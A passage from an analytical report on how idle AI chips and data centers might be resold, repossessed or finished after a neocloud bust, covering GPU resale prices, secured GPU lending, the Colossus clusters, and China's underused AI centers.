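Prices also depend on where the chips are. In China, where US export controls have kept new chips scarce, dealers were asking up to $3.4 million for a B300 server in November, five to six times the US price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026). *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported that even five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price there, to as much as $82,000. An American creditor could not legally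 sell to these buyers. Barkr says that lenders' valuations often don't account for this.

### The supercomputer on eBay

In October 2026, Core 4 Solutions listed a retired AI supercomputer on eBay for $59.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. Its 300 racks held 4,200 AMD processors and 9,600 A100 GPUs of the older version, which has 40 gigabytes of memory. Each rack contained three management machines and four servers with eight A100s each, according to the Russian site ServerNews' *На eBay выставили б/у суперкомпьютер за $60 миллионов* (2026).

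The asking price of $59.7 million came to about $6,200 per GPU, including each GPU's share of the other equipment. ServerNews estimated that the GPUs alone were worth $24 million, or $2,500 each, the processors $3 million and the memory $1.1 million. Together, these parts were worth less than half the asking price. ServerNews still thought the price reasonable, since it included racks, cooling and network cards, and a single new Nvidia rack can cost $7.8 million. But the price made sense only for a buyer who wanted to run the cluster, because a dealer could not have recovered that much by selling the parts.

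In September the cloud company RunPod was charging $1.59 an hour for an A100, according to IntuitionLabs. At that rate, such a buyer could have recovered the $6,200 price of each GPU in a little over five months by renting it out around the clock. In practice it would take longer, because some of the GPUs would sit idle and the 40-gigabyte version may rent for less. The buyer would also need a building with almost four megawatts of power for the GPUs alone, at 400 watts each.

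The Hungarian site HardverFokusz's *AI szuperszámítógépet árulnak az eBay-en* (2026) counted 11 people following the listing. It ended on October 28, and whether the cluster sold does not seem to be publicly known. PCWPlus' *Közel 20 milliárd forintért vehetsz magadnak 10 ezer Nvidia chipet* notes that the listing may simply have expired, so the $59.7 million is only an asking price. Technology sites treated the offer of 9,600 GPUs as a curiosity, even though JPMorgan estimated that companies would ship 16.3 million AI chips that year. The used market has never had to absorb anything as large as the stock of a failed neocloud.

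### What stops a cluster from being sold in pieces

The A100 comes as a card or a module, and the form affects its resale price. The card plugs into a standard slot in many ordinary servers. The module, which most large clusters use, fits only a special board that usually holds four or eight of them. Loose modules sell cheaply "since most can't do anything with them," according to a Reddit commenter quoted by IntuitionLabs. In practice, the smallest useful unit is a complete eight-GPU server.

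Nvidia's newest systems are even harder to split up. In a GB300 rack, 72 GPUs share one internal network and sit on boards with Nvidia's own CPUs, so a buyer can't pull out eight of them and put them in an ordinary server. The rack is liquid-cooled, so it needs a building with the right pipes and pumps as well as enough power. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, relies entirely on liquid cooling, according to Philpot.

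Breaking up a cluster also wastes its network, because someone who buys a few servers has little use for switches that connect thousands. Even a server that is easy to move loses value when it leaves the data center. Barkr says an H100 server is worth more in a working data center with secure power than in a warehouse.

Old chips eventually lose software support too. In 2025 Nvidia dropped the V100, introduced in 2017, from new versions of CUDA, the software most AI programs use to run on its GPUs. A V100 still works with older versions, but its owner gradually loses access to new programs. Sellers ask about $800 for one.

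Owners could prepare for some of this. Vincent (2026) reports in *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem* that Linda Li of the hardware recovery company Re-Teck argues owners should plan a second use for the machines before installing them, or risk leaving valuable equipment idle. A company racing to open a data center has little reason to plan that far ahead.

### Reselling the contract instead of the chips

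Even a cluster that can't be moved can be rented to someone else. The AI startups that brokers described to The Information in December 2026 were passing rented capacity on to other users, without moving any hardware. McKay (2026), in *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute*, adds that one of them was a well-known company earning tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business, so even a company that isn't failing can rent too much. One broker expected AI developers to rent out their GPUs between training runs.

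Tenants reselling chip time may accept lower prices than owners would. A tenant with a fixed contract owes the same amount whether or not anyone uses the chip, so almost any offer is better than none. If it pays $10 an hour and can resell the time for $4, it loses $6 instead of $10. In a bust, many such tenants could push rents below the level at which owners would shut down, but only until their contracts ended or they ran out of money. Some contracts may also forbid resale.

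The resales of late 2026 don't yet show a collapse in demand. McKay notes that rent indexes were fairly steady, although they mostly cover neoclouds and not the much larger hyperscalers. Some other startups, which rent GPUs and sell inference on them, were struggling to find enough capacity and had started to buy their own chips, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*. Those startups could also buy used servers.

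### Which chips could reach small buyers

Whether a chip could reach a small buyer depends on its packaging as well as its age.

| | Gaming card (RTX 3080) | Eight-GPU server (H100) | Liquid-cooled rack (GB300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | under $650 used, in mid-2022 | $150,000–180,000 used | $6.5 million or more new |
| Power | about 0.3 kilowatts | about 11 kilowatts with cooling | over 100 kilowatts |
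| Where it can run | a home computer | an ordinary data center or university machine room | a hall with liquid cooling |
| Likely buyer | almost anyone | a university, startup or neocloud | a neocloud or hyperscaler |

V100s and A100s are the most likely to spread widely, and the versions on ordinary cards could reach individuals. H100s and H200s in eight-GPU servers could reach universities and startups if prices fell far enough. If prices fell 80 percent, a server with eight H100s would cost $30,000 to $36,000, which many research groups could afford.

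Blackwell B200 and B300 chips also come in eight-GPU servers, which dealers can ship, but a new B300 server costs about $500,000, so its first secondhand buyers would probably be neoclouds. Blackwell chips in GB200 and GB300 racks would mostly stay where they are, as would Rubin racks. Small users could rent time on the racks, but the racks themselves would go to whoever took over the building or had another building ready for them.

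The A100s and H100s that a university could take away would be a small part of the computing capacity left after a bust, because most of it is in newer chips. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity is less than a year old.

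## Who takes control when the owner defaults

A neocloud that can't earn enough from its chips, or sell them for enough to repay its debts, will eventually miss a loan payment. Who controls the machines after that depends on the loan contract, the building lease and, in most large failures, a bankruptcy court. American law matters most because most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States.

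### From a missed payment to a sale

Most GPU loans are secured, meaning the lender can claim the chips if the borrower doesn't pay. After a missed payment, the borrower usually gets a short grace period. Then the lender can demand the whole loan back at once.

Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of rules that every US state has adopted, lets the lender repossess the chips without going to court, as long as it doesn't breach the peace. The lender can also disable the machines and sell them where they stand, or lease them to another company. The sale or lease has to be commercially reasonable, so the lender couldn't sell a $600 million cluster to an affiliate for $50 million. If the proceeds don't cover the debt, the borrower normally owes the rest, unless the loan is non-recourse. *GPU Financing for Data Centers*, a GPU lender's guide, explains that under a non-recourse loan the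 lender can take only the collateral.

A landlord can end the lease of a tenant that stops paying rent, but it doesn't own the chips in the hall. The lender has no automatic right to use the hall, so careful lenders get the landlord to agree in advance to give them some weeks or months to remove the equipment or find someone to run it there. Four different companies could own the GPUs, lease the building, hold the power contract and owe the debt, and PYMNTS's *How $100 Million CFOs Are Setting Their Neocloud Budgets* suggests that a neocloud's customers should find out which company does each.

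A borrower can halt the seizures by filing for bankruptcy. Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells itself, and an automatic stay stops lenders and landlords from taking anything without the court's permission. The lender can ask the court for protection, usually regular payments, against a fall in the value of its collateral. Those payments would be expensive for a company whose main asset is chips. A $600 million cluster that loses a third of its value in a year loses almost $17 million a month, and a borrower that can't compensate the lender for the loss may have to surrender the machines.

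The landlord also has to wait while the company decides whether to keep the lease, which can take 120 days, or up to 210 with the court's permission. The company must pay rent for the period after the filing. If it gives up the lease, the landlord gets the hall back and a claim for lost rent, which the law caps at one to three years' worth. If it keeps the lease and pays the arrears, it can usually transfer the lease to a buyer, even when the contract forbids that.

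Most large cases end in an auction. The winner gets the assets free of the old debts, and the lender's claim moves to the proceeds. A lender can also make a credit bid, using the debt it is owed in place of cash. Suppose a neocloud owes $720 million on its chips and the best outside offer is $450 million. The lender can bid $500 million of the debt and take the chips without paying cash. This makes sense if it expects to get more than $450 million by renting them out or selling them later. Courts can restrict credit bids for good cause, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that if a bankruptcy plan auctions collateral free of a lender's claim over the lender's objection, it must let the lender make a credit bid.

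A lender that acquires the chips through a credit bid still needs cash to run them. If the collateral were 20,000 Nvidia B200s, bought for $50,000 each, electricity and a rented hall would cost roughly $110 million a year at Epoch AI's prices. The lender would also need cash to buy anything outside its collateral, which might include the building lease and the power contract.

At this point, the chips and the building can easily end up under the control of different parties. The chip lender might win the servers and truck them to a cheaper site, while the landlord leases the hall to a hyperscaler that wants to install newer ones. This is fairly simple with eight-GPU servers. The lender on a liquid-cooled GB300 rack has more reason to reach a deal with the landlord, because few other halls could take the rack. Landlords know the risk of a tenant defaulting. CRE Daily's *Neocloud Tenants Spark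 Data Center Financing Concerns* reports that investors prefer tenants with strong credit, and that deals with neoclouds increasingly need custom leases or outside credit support.

Many defaults may never reach an auction. A lender that doesn't want to own a cluster can give the borrower more time in exchange for a higher interest rate or a share of the company. The borrower then keeps control of the machines.

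### How far the chips cover the debt

A lender's willingness to wait depends on how much of the debt the chips would cover. At an advance rate of 80 percent, a lender would put up $800 million against $1 billion of chips. If the borrower repaid 10 percent of the loan and then defaulted, it would still owe $720 million. If the chips had lost 40 percent of their value by then, they would be worth $600 million, leaving the lender $120 million short. At an advance rate of 50 percent, the remaining debt would be $450 million, and the same chips would cover it with $150 million to spare.

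The guide for GPU borrowers gives a typical down payment of 20 to 50 percent, so both rates are realistic. Two actual deals fall between them. CoreWeave borrowed about 70 percent of the price of its H100 servers in 2023, according to Wing VC's *How the GPU Became Collateral*. The investment firm Apollo provided $3.5 billion toward $5.4 billion of hardware for xAI, or about 65 percent, according to crypto.news.

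| Advance rate | Debt after 10% repaid | Chips minus debt after a 40% fall | Share of debt recovered after an 80% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $720 million | −$120 million | 28% |
| 70% | $630 million | −$30 million | 32% |
| 65% | $585 million | +$15 million | 34% |
| 50% | $450 million | +$150 million | 44% |

Lower advance rates protect lenders from an ordinary decline in chip prices but not from a collapse. Even the most cautious lender in the table would lose more than half its money if chips sold for a fifth of their original price. The table also leaves out legal fees and any further fall in chip prices during the months before a sale.

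Fast repayment helps the lender as much as a large down payment. The guide describes loans that run for 12 to 36 months. A borrower repaying $800 million in equal parts over three years would owe $533 million after one year, and the chips could lose 46 percent of their value before they were worth less than the debt. If the loan ran for five years, the borrower would owe $640 million after the first year, and the chips could lose only 36 percent. SemiAnalysis says that most GPU lending is based on a five-year contract with a backstop, a promise by a stronger company to pay if the customer doesn't.

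The customer seems to matter more to lenders than the chips do. Wing VC reports that CoreWeave can borrow at 2.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate when a hyperscaler has signed the rental contract, and at 4.5 to 5.5 points above it when the customer is weaker, for much the same hardware. Pricing loans this way makes sense while contracts hold, but if a customer fails in a general bust, the lender has to rely on the chips just when other lenders are selling theirs. Makhana Mornings' *Who carries the risk when AI chips are financed?* (2026) points out that the equipment, the customer's contract and the loan can all have different timelines. If the rental contract ends before the loan does, the lender is exposed to whatever the market will pay.

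### Colossus

The best-known AI cluster that lenders might take over is Colossus, a group of data centers in and around Memphis that Elon Musk's xAI built before it merged with SpaceX. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, May 2026) reported that the lenders behind a $5 billion debt deal of June 2025 had the right to take over Colossus, with its 200,000 GPUs, if xAI defaulted, and to rent it to other AI companies until they had their money back.

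There is little evidence for this right, and the right had probably lapsed by the time she wrote. Fortune (2025), which she cites for the deal, describes two kinds of term loan and a set of secured notes but mentions no right to run or rent out the cluster. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Musk’s X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026) reported that Musk's companies were about to repay all of that debt. SpaceX's IPO prospectus, filed later that year, confirms that the company used a new $20 billion loan to pay off xAI's fixed-rate loans, floating-rate loans and 12.5 percent secured notes.

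The new loan is unsecured, so its lenders have no claim on any particular chips. Its interest rate is only 0.75 to 1.75 percentage points above the benchmark. The same machines had backed much more expensive debt when xAI was a young, unprofitable, independent company.

Still, McNulty's description is legally plausible because Article 9 allows a lender to lease out collateral. A lender that expected to rent out a cluster would also want the contract to specify access to the building, power and software.

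Colossus 2, the newer site, has a different arrangement. TipRanks' *How Musk's xAI Is Relying on Unusual Financing* reports that in 2025 the investment firm Valor Equity Partners was setting up a special purpose vehicle to buy hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI, which could buy them later. The vehicle was to raise $7.5 billion from shareholders, including up to $2 billion from Nvidia, and $12.5 billion in debt. McNulty says that only the chips back the debt and that the lenders include Apollo and another fund, Diameter.

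In such a structure the vehicle already owns the chips. If the tenant stopped paying, the vehicle could end the lease and look for another tenant. Its lenders would take control only if the vehicle then missed its own payments. They could seize the chips or, if the loan agreement allowed it, the vehicle's shares. Seizing the shares would leave the vehicle's existing contracts in place.

If the tenant filed for bankruptcy, it would have to choose between paying for the lease and giving the chips back. But if the tenant had an option to buy the chips at a trivial price, a court might decide that the lease was really a loan and that the tenant had owned the chips all along. The vehicle would then have to wait for the court along with the other secured lenders. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns that such structures separate the people who bear the financial risk from those who run the machines,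 and turn ordinary financial trouble into disputes among many parties.

The same people can also hold positions at both the lessor and the lessee. According to SpaceWar, the chip leases commit SpaceX to pay Valor a total of about $20.2 billion, and Valor's head, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. If SpaceX stopped paying, his firm would have to decide how hard to press a company he helps oversee.

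The power supply has another owner. TipRanks reports that xAI formed a joint venture, Stateline Power, to supply Colossus 2 with more than a gigawatt. Its partner, Solaris Energy, owned 50.1 percent of the venture, which had borrowed up to $550 million of its own. Lenders who took the chips and wanted to keep them running in place would have to deal with SpaceX for the site and Stateline for the power. They could avoid both by moving the chips, but they would need another site with the right cooling.

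### A cluster without its staff

McNulty's main argument is that a lender could win every legal dispute and still end up with a cluster that doesn't work well. She and Bader both give a failure rate of about 9 percent a year. Her figure comes from Meta's training of Llama 3, in which 16,384 H100s suffered 148 GPU failures and 72 failures of their attached memory in 54 days. That is 1.3 percent of the chips, which she scales up to a full year. Each failure interrupted training, but not every failed chip is beyond repair, so an owner may need to replace fewer than 9 percent a year.

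At that rate, a cluster with 200,000 GPUs would have about 50 failures a day. If technicians were kept out for three weeks while lawyers argued over access, around 1,000 failures would accumulate. Customers running inference might barely notice, because the other servers would keep working, but a training run across the whole cluster would stop repeatedly.

Some faults are hard to detect. McNulty describes silent data corruption, in which a chip gives wrong answers without crashing, so a training run lasting several days can finish normally but produce a damaged model. Experienced staff know which racks overheat in summer and which cooling loops have been unreliable since the last software update, but McNulty says they don't write this down.

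That is probably an exaggeration. Nvidia and the cloud company Crusoe both make software that detects failing machines and handles some faults automatically. But a lender would find the technicians' remaining knowledge hard to value and even harder to keep. An aircraft lender can call on certified appraisers, standard maintenance records and pilots who will fly a repossessed plane to its next owner. GPU lenders have little of this. They could offer the technicians bonuses to stay or hire another neocloud to run the cluster, but they would have to act before the technicians found other jobs.

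The lender has another reason to keep the company running until the sale. Bidders can see that a cluster works if it is still serving customers, but if it has been shut down for three months, they have to guess how many of the chips still work.

### SpaceX as a landlord

In May 2026, SpaceX voluntarily agreed to lease all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a direct competitor, as the lenders might have done after a default. The site has more than 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts of capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that the site's mix of chip types made it unsuitable for training Musk's model, Grok, so Anthropic used it for inference. SpaceX had already moved its training to Colossus 2.

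Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs to May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. At that rent, a lender with a $5 billion claim on the computers could have recovered its money in four months, before running costs. Morningstar calculates that SpaceX would recoup the cost of its clusters in under a month, but it assumes a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for the computing hardware alone. At Epoch AI's full cost of $44 million per megawatt, a 300-megawatt site would take almost 11 months to pay back. That payback would still be remarkably fast, and it depended on a shortage.

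The contract is also much less firm than its end date suggests. Three years of rent would total $45 billion, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice, so only about $3.75 billion is guaranteed at any moment. Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease followed by the 90-day notice period, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reports that he also reserved the right to take back the computing capacity if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity," and Willison thought Musk would presumably decide what counted. A lender who took over a cluster with a tenant on these terms could rely on about three months of income.

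Parekh says that SpaceX rents chips to Google and others on similar 90-day terms, and that rent from Anthropic and Google made its June stock market listing possible. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than twice the division's revenue for all of 2025. If Anthropic paid its full rent, it accounted for about half of the third-quarter revenue.

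After Anthropic declined in November to renew its lease on the 50,000 H200s, SpaceX offered them to new tenants from early 2027 for about $5 an hour each, 23 percent below the market rate at the time. Rented around the clock, they would bring in about $2.2 billion a year, about $670 million less than at the market rate. SpaceX can absorb the lost revenue, but a neocloud that had borrowed against the old rent might not be able to.

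The failures are still a forecast, though. In October 2026, The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* described a shakeout yet to come, and no neocloud bankruptcy seems to have made the news this year. But investors are nervous, and shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, two large neoclouds, both fell 11 percent on a single day in late November, as rents were declining.

Borrowing has also become harder, according to Musk. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, quotes him as saying that lenders have almost entirely cut off companies without substantial income from outside AI data centers, and that more than 200 neoclouds face "guppy-level death and consolidation." Musk competes with those neoclouds, and he also boasted that SpaceX had raised $40 billion of debt for GPUs. Strong borrowers do get lower interest rates, which is consistent with his claim, but a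 few large bankruptcies would be better evidence.

### Who would buy

If neoclouds did fail in large numbers, the winning bidders would need cash, somewhere to run the chips, and a use for them.

| Buyer | Cash | Power and buildings | Main motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders | can bid their debt, but need cash to operate | almost none | to recover the loan |
| Hyperscalers | most, though less than before | plenty, but often full | to gain sites and customers cheaply |
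| AI developers | depends on investors | mostly rented | to train and run their own models |
| Chip makers | strong while chips sell | few | to protect sales and honor guarantees |
| Governments | can borrow, but act slowly | some public computing centers | public access, research or security |

Lenders are the most likely to get the chips at first, because a credit bid costs them so little, but they are also the least suited to keeping them. A lender such as Apollo would have to hire a company to run the machines, find tenants and negotiate for power, so it would probably soon look for a buyer or a partner.

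The hyperscalers are in the best position to take over the machines from lenders, provided they avoid financial distress themselves, which Wu told the Harvard Gazette he expects them to do. Feeley similarly expects that companies with strong credit and their own electricity supply will buy the rest at a discount.

But he thinks they will want the powered site, and that the chips will be worth little more than old stock. Suppose the hardware in Epoch AI's $44 billion, one-gigawatt center fell to a tenth of its price while everything else kept half its value. The hardware would be worth $3 billion and the facility $7 billion, although the hardware had cost more than twice as much as the facility. A hyperscaler might then bid for the site and leave the chips to another buyer. If the chips were still recent, it would have good reason to buy both.

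Google has guaranteed lease payments in the neocloud Fluidstack's $50 billion data center deal with Anthropic, according to McNulty. If Fluidstack couldn't pay, Google would owe rent on the sites whether or not it used them, which would give it an advantage over bidders with no prior commitment to the sites.

AI developers have the most obvious use for a cluster but may have the least money in a bust. SpaceX is an exception because it also earns money from rockets and its Starlink satellite internet service. Anthropic's return of the H200s also suggests that developers may not want old chips, even at a very low price, when newer ones are available. However, many developers were still renewing contracts for Hopper chips early in the year.

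Nvidia might buy defaulted owners' GPUs to protect its own sales, because nearly new GPUs sold at a deep discount would compete with the ones it wants to sell. Wing VC says that Nvidia and Google increasingly promise to cover lenders' losses if demand disappears. In August 2026, Nvidia announced preliminary agreements with six financial firms, which hope to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time, according to Makhana Mornings. In a bust, any guarantees Nvidia had given would come due while its own sales were falling. It might prefer to take over some clusters and rent them out slowly, but it would need to use other companies' buildings.

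Governments could outbid any other buyer for a single cluster, but an American bankruptcy auction can be over in two or three months, so a government would usually have to buy the cluster later from whoever won. Export controls would rule out some foreign buyers.

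## Half-built and empty data centers

A lender that takes over a working cluster can rent it out, but a half-built data center earns nothing until someone pays to finish it. Many unfinished sites would therefore lose a larger share of their value in a bust than finished ones.

### When a site is worth finishing

A buyer should finish a half-built data center if the income it expects is worth more than the money it still has to spend. The difference between the two is the most the buyer should pay for the site. The failed developer's spending doesn't affect the decision, because that money is gone whether or not the data center is finished.

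Epoch AI estimates that everything except computing hardware costs $14 billion per gigawatt, or $14 million per megawatt. Bernstein's breakdown suggests that power and cooling equipment accounts for roughly $11 million of this, leaving $3 million for the land, foundations and shell. Suppose that after a bust a finished hall would earn its landlord $1.5 million a year per megawatt after running costs. That is 18 percent less than the $1.8 million that would justify building one from scratch. At Epoch AI's yearly charge of 13 percent, that income is worth about $11.5 million today.

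| Stage when work stopped | Already spent, per megawatt | Still to spend | Most a buyer should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land with a promised grid connection | $0.5 million | $13.5 million | nothing, unless it can wait |
| Foundations | $1 million | $13 million | nothing, unless it can wait |
| Finished shell | $3 million | $11 million | $0.5 million |
| Equipped hall | $14 million | $0 | $11.5 million |

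The split of the $3 million among the first three stages is a guess, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. An 18 percent fall in rent reduces the value of an equipped hall by 18 percent and the value of a shell by more than 80 percent. The developer of a shell has paid for only about a fifth of the facility, even though the building may look almost complete from the road.

Bare land can still sell, because its owner can wait for rents to recover. In August 2026 the developer Yondr and the investment firm Cerberus bought 40 acres in Manassas, Virginia, for a 72-megawatt campus that they expect to open in 2029. According to *Yondr & Cerberus buy Virginia site for data centre* (Mitchell, 2026), the site is attractive because it offers early access to power in a region that is short of it. By Epoch AI's cost estimate, the buyers would still have to spend about $1 billion on the facility. If a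 bust freed up power at neighboring sites, this site would lose much of its advantage.

The cost of finishing a shell could also fall. If suppliers with canceled orders cut prices for cooling and power equipment by a quarter, the shell in the table would be worth about $3.3 million, slightly more than its developer had spent.

The buyer's cost of borrowing matters at least as much. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that in 2026 CoreWeave paid about 7 percent on a loan backed by a contract with Meta, while the Texas developer Fermi paid 12.3 to 16.9 percent on loans for turbines and other equipment. If a buyer had to earn 7 percent on the whole project, the hall's income would be worth about $12.8 million per megawatt, more than the $11 million still to be spent on finishing the shell. At 16.9 percent, the income would be worth only $7.8 million. A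 hyperscaler could therefore profit from finishing a site that would lose money for its original developer.

An owner with idle chips has a further reason to finish a half-built data center, because it could then earn money from the chips too. A megawatt can run about 800 H100s. If customers rented them half the time at October's $2.74 an hour, the chips would bring in more than $8 million a year after running costs, enough to pay for completing a shell in under a year and a half. Amazon, which has allegedly been storing Nvidia racks at sites without electricity, would be in this position. Rents would be lower in a bust, but the owner would already have paid for the chips.

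### China's empty AI centers

China has already had a local glut of AI data centers. Local governments, state-backed firms and property speculators launched more than 500 of them in 2023 and 2024, and over 150 were operating by early 2025, according to EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that many of the new buildings were empty. It also reported that up to 80 percent of the new computing capacity was unused, an often-repeated figure that AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) traces to Chinese news outlets.

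Developers built many data centers in remote places with cheap land and electricity and designed them for training large models. Demand then moved toward inference, partly because the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that others could adapt instead of training their own. Of the 144 companies that had registered with China's internet regulator to develop large language models, only about 10 percent were still investing in large-scale training, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*. MIT Technology Review found that some operators had never planned to do much AI work and mainly wanted subsidized power or state-backed loans.

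TechSpot's *China's AI craze has led to empty data centers* reports that the monthly rent for a server with eight H100s fell from a peak of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000 yuan ($10,345). That is about $1.77 per GPU-hour, several times what an American owner would save per hour by switching off an H100. Yet some operators left their centers idle rather than run them at a loss. They may have had weaker chips, or too few customers to cover the cost of keeping a whole site open. According to TechSpot, Xiao Li, a property contractor who had moved into data centers, told MIT Technology Review that everyone seemed to be selling GPUs but few were buying.

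The government tried to slow construction and find users for existing data centers. Reuters (2025) reported in July that the state planner was reviewing the whole sector and had barred local governments from small computing projects. New projects would need to meet a minimum rate of use and have a customer's agreement to buy computing power. Officials and developers had canceled more than 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023.

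Beijing also wanted the state telecom companies to connect the centers into one national cloud that could sell their spare capacity. That is difficult because the centers use different chips, including Nvidia's and Huawei's, which need different software. Connections to many western centers were also too slow, missing the government's target of a 20-millisecond delay to eastern users by 2025. Local authorities tried simpler remedies too. A new center in Zhengzhou reportedly gave free computing vouchers to local technology companies, which is close to the cheap access that optimists expect after an American bust.

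Most of the extra capacity seems to have remained unused by 2026. *全国500座智算中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that, by an official think tank's count, China's AI centers could have supplied about 3.8 billion chip-hours in 2025. Customers used 1.4 billion of them, or about 37 percent. A research institute belonging to the server maker Inspur put average use at about 30 percent. Reuters' sources had estimated 20 to 30 percent in mid-2025, so use may have risen slightly, but the estimates probably measure different things.

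The count also seems incomplete. About 430,000 chips running all year would supply 3.8 billion chip-hours. Huxiu estimates that one Chinese manufacturer's most advanced production line alone can make 2.6 million AI chips in 2026. The missing chips may include many that big technology companies own and keep busy. Alibaba's chief executive said almost none of the chips in its cloud were idle.

The word "utilization" also causes confusion. Huxiu's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) distinguishes five meanings: the share of racks that hold machines, the share of machines switched on, how much of the chips' computing capacity is used, how much of that computation advances a training run, and how much of it earns money. At one center in western China, machines filled less than half of the racks and ran at less than 30 percent of capacity, so the center used less than 15 percent of its designed capacity.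 It cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

Data centers can sit empty even during a shortage of computing. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, said in November 2026 that places with cheap power lacked customers, while places with customers lacked power, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, also blames incompatible software for leaving weaker chips idle.

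Data centers in good locations did find tenants. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) finds that developers were building and filling new AI centers very quickly, even though vacancy across all Chinese data centers was high. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupied about a fifth of the country's data center capacity and rented nearly all of it. Two years of rapidly growing demand therefore went largely to new buildings in good locations, while many older ones stayed half-empty.

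China also kept building centers of the wrong kind, with nearly 400 more AI centers planned or under construction in mid-2026. According to Huxiu, this is because superiors judge local officials by the money invested, the number of racks and their total speed, whereas a company cares about whether customers use the machines. A local government may therefore finish a site that no commercial buyer would want, but it can also run out of money. Early in 2026, all work stopped on a project at a Guangzhou computing center after its shareholders failed to pay in the capital they had promised.

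### The leases Microsoft dropped

In March 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen said Microsoft had abandoned projects in the United States and Europe that would have used 2 gigawatts of power. They said Microsoft had more capacity than its demand forecast required, largely because it had decided not to support additional training work for OpenAI (Reuters, *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*, 2025).

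Most of these leases were still unsigned. Bisnow's *Microsoft Canceling Data Center Leases, Walking Away From Deals, Analysts Say* reports that the 2 gigawatts were pending leases, and that Microsoft had separately canceled or postponed some existing ones. A landlord who loses a prospective tenant may not have started building, so the 2 gigawatts shouldn't count as empty data centers. Microsoft replied that it might adjust its pace in some areas but would keep growing in every region.

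Google and Meta soon took some of the space Microsoft gave up. TD Cowen said Google took space outside the United States and Meta took space inside it, according to Fidelity's *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*. Data Center Dynamics places Meta's share in Europe instead. Neither source gives the amount the two companies took, so some of the 2 gigawatts may have had no immediate taker.

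One hyperscaler's pullback thus gave Google and Meta an opportunity. In a general bust, they might also be canceling leases, so the episode is better evidence for what would happen if a single large tenant got into trouble while the rest of the industry kept growing.

### Mining sites with a second life

Bitcoin miners spent years securing large power connections in places with cheap electricity, and AI companies now want those connections. In June 2026, the data center developer AiOnX agreed to pay $500 million for a major stake in the bitcoin miner Genesis Digital Assets (Amir, 2026, *A top data center provider is spending $500 million*). AiOnX plans to convert the mining sites into AI centers for hyperscalers.

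A company that converts a mining site for AI reuses the power connection and the land but not much else. Mining machines work in simple sheds, and they can stop for an hour when electricity is expensive. AI customers want backup power, much stronger cooling and a fast network. Based on the costs in the table above, the company would still have to spend most of the $14 million per megawatt. The $500 million also paid for part of a company, so it isn't the price of a mining site alone.

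These conversions show that buyers will pay for a power connection even when they have to replace nearly everything attached to it. Data Center Frontier's *Land & Expand* (2026) finds that access to power and committed customers were central to several more recent deals, including one involving Hut 8, another company with a mining background.

After an AI bust, the conversions could reverse, with cryptocurrency miners moving their machines into AI data centers. Miners wouldn't use most of the expensive cooling and would pay mainly for cheap electricity. That would give remote sites a buyer, but only while mining was profitable.

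### Landlords without tenants

Alex Davis, who runs the investment firm Disruptive, has put billions of dollars into technology companies. In late 2025, he told his investors that he expected a "significant financing crisis" as soon as 2027 or 2028 among developers building data centers without tenants (Roytburg, 2025, *An AI super-bull who just backed the Nvidia-Groq deal*). These developers rely on short-term loans to build for customers they hope to find later. When the loans come due, a developer with an empty building can't easily refinance, even if people are using more AI than ever.

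Davis also argues that hyperscalers will own their data centers instead of renting them, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly $1.3 trillion they have committed to future leases. A landlord with one of those leases is much better off than one still looking for a tenant. But Jim Chanos, who is betting against some converted mining companies, thinks even landlords with customers will struggle, because companies that host AI chips are becoming interchangeable. Digital Realty, a large landlord, replied to Fortune that it builds in places where customers can't easily find a substitute.

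By early December 2026, a few warning signs had appeared, but apparently no lender had foreclosed on a large AI data center. Crusoe paused a plan for a center in Wyoming after failing to win customers, including Google, according to *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan* (Collins, 2026).

Fermi is a closer match for Davis's warning. *Fermi Lands Its First Anchor Customer And Names A CEO* (Bleeker, 2026) reports that the company announced a first major customer in August for Project Matador, its planned Texas campus, but was running short of cash. In December the project was still waiting on a non-binding letter of intent, Cape Fear Advisors reports. Fermi's lenders have claims on its turbines and other equipment. If Fermi failed, they could remove that equipment and sell it to a site with customers, and whoever took over the land would have to buy more equipment to finish the campus.

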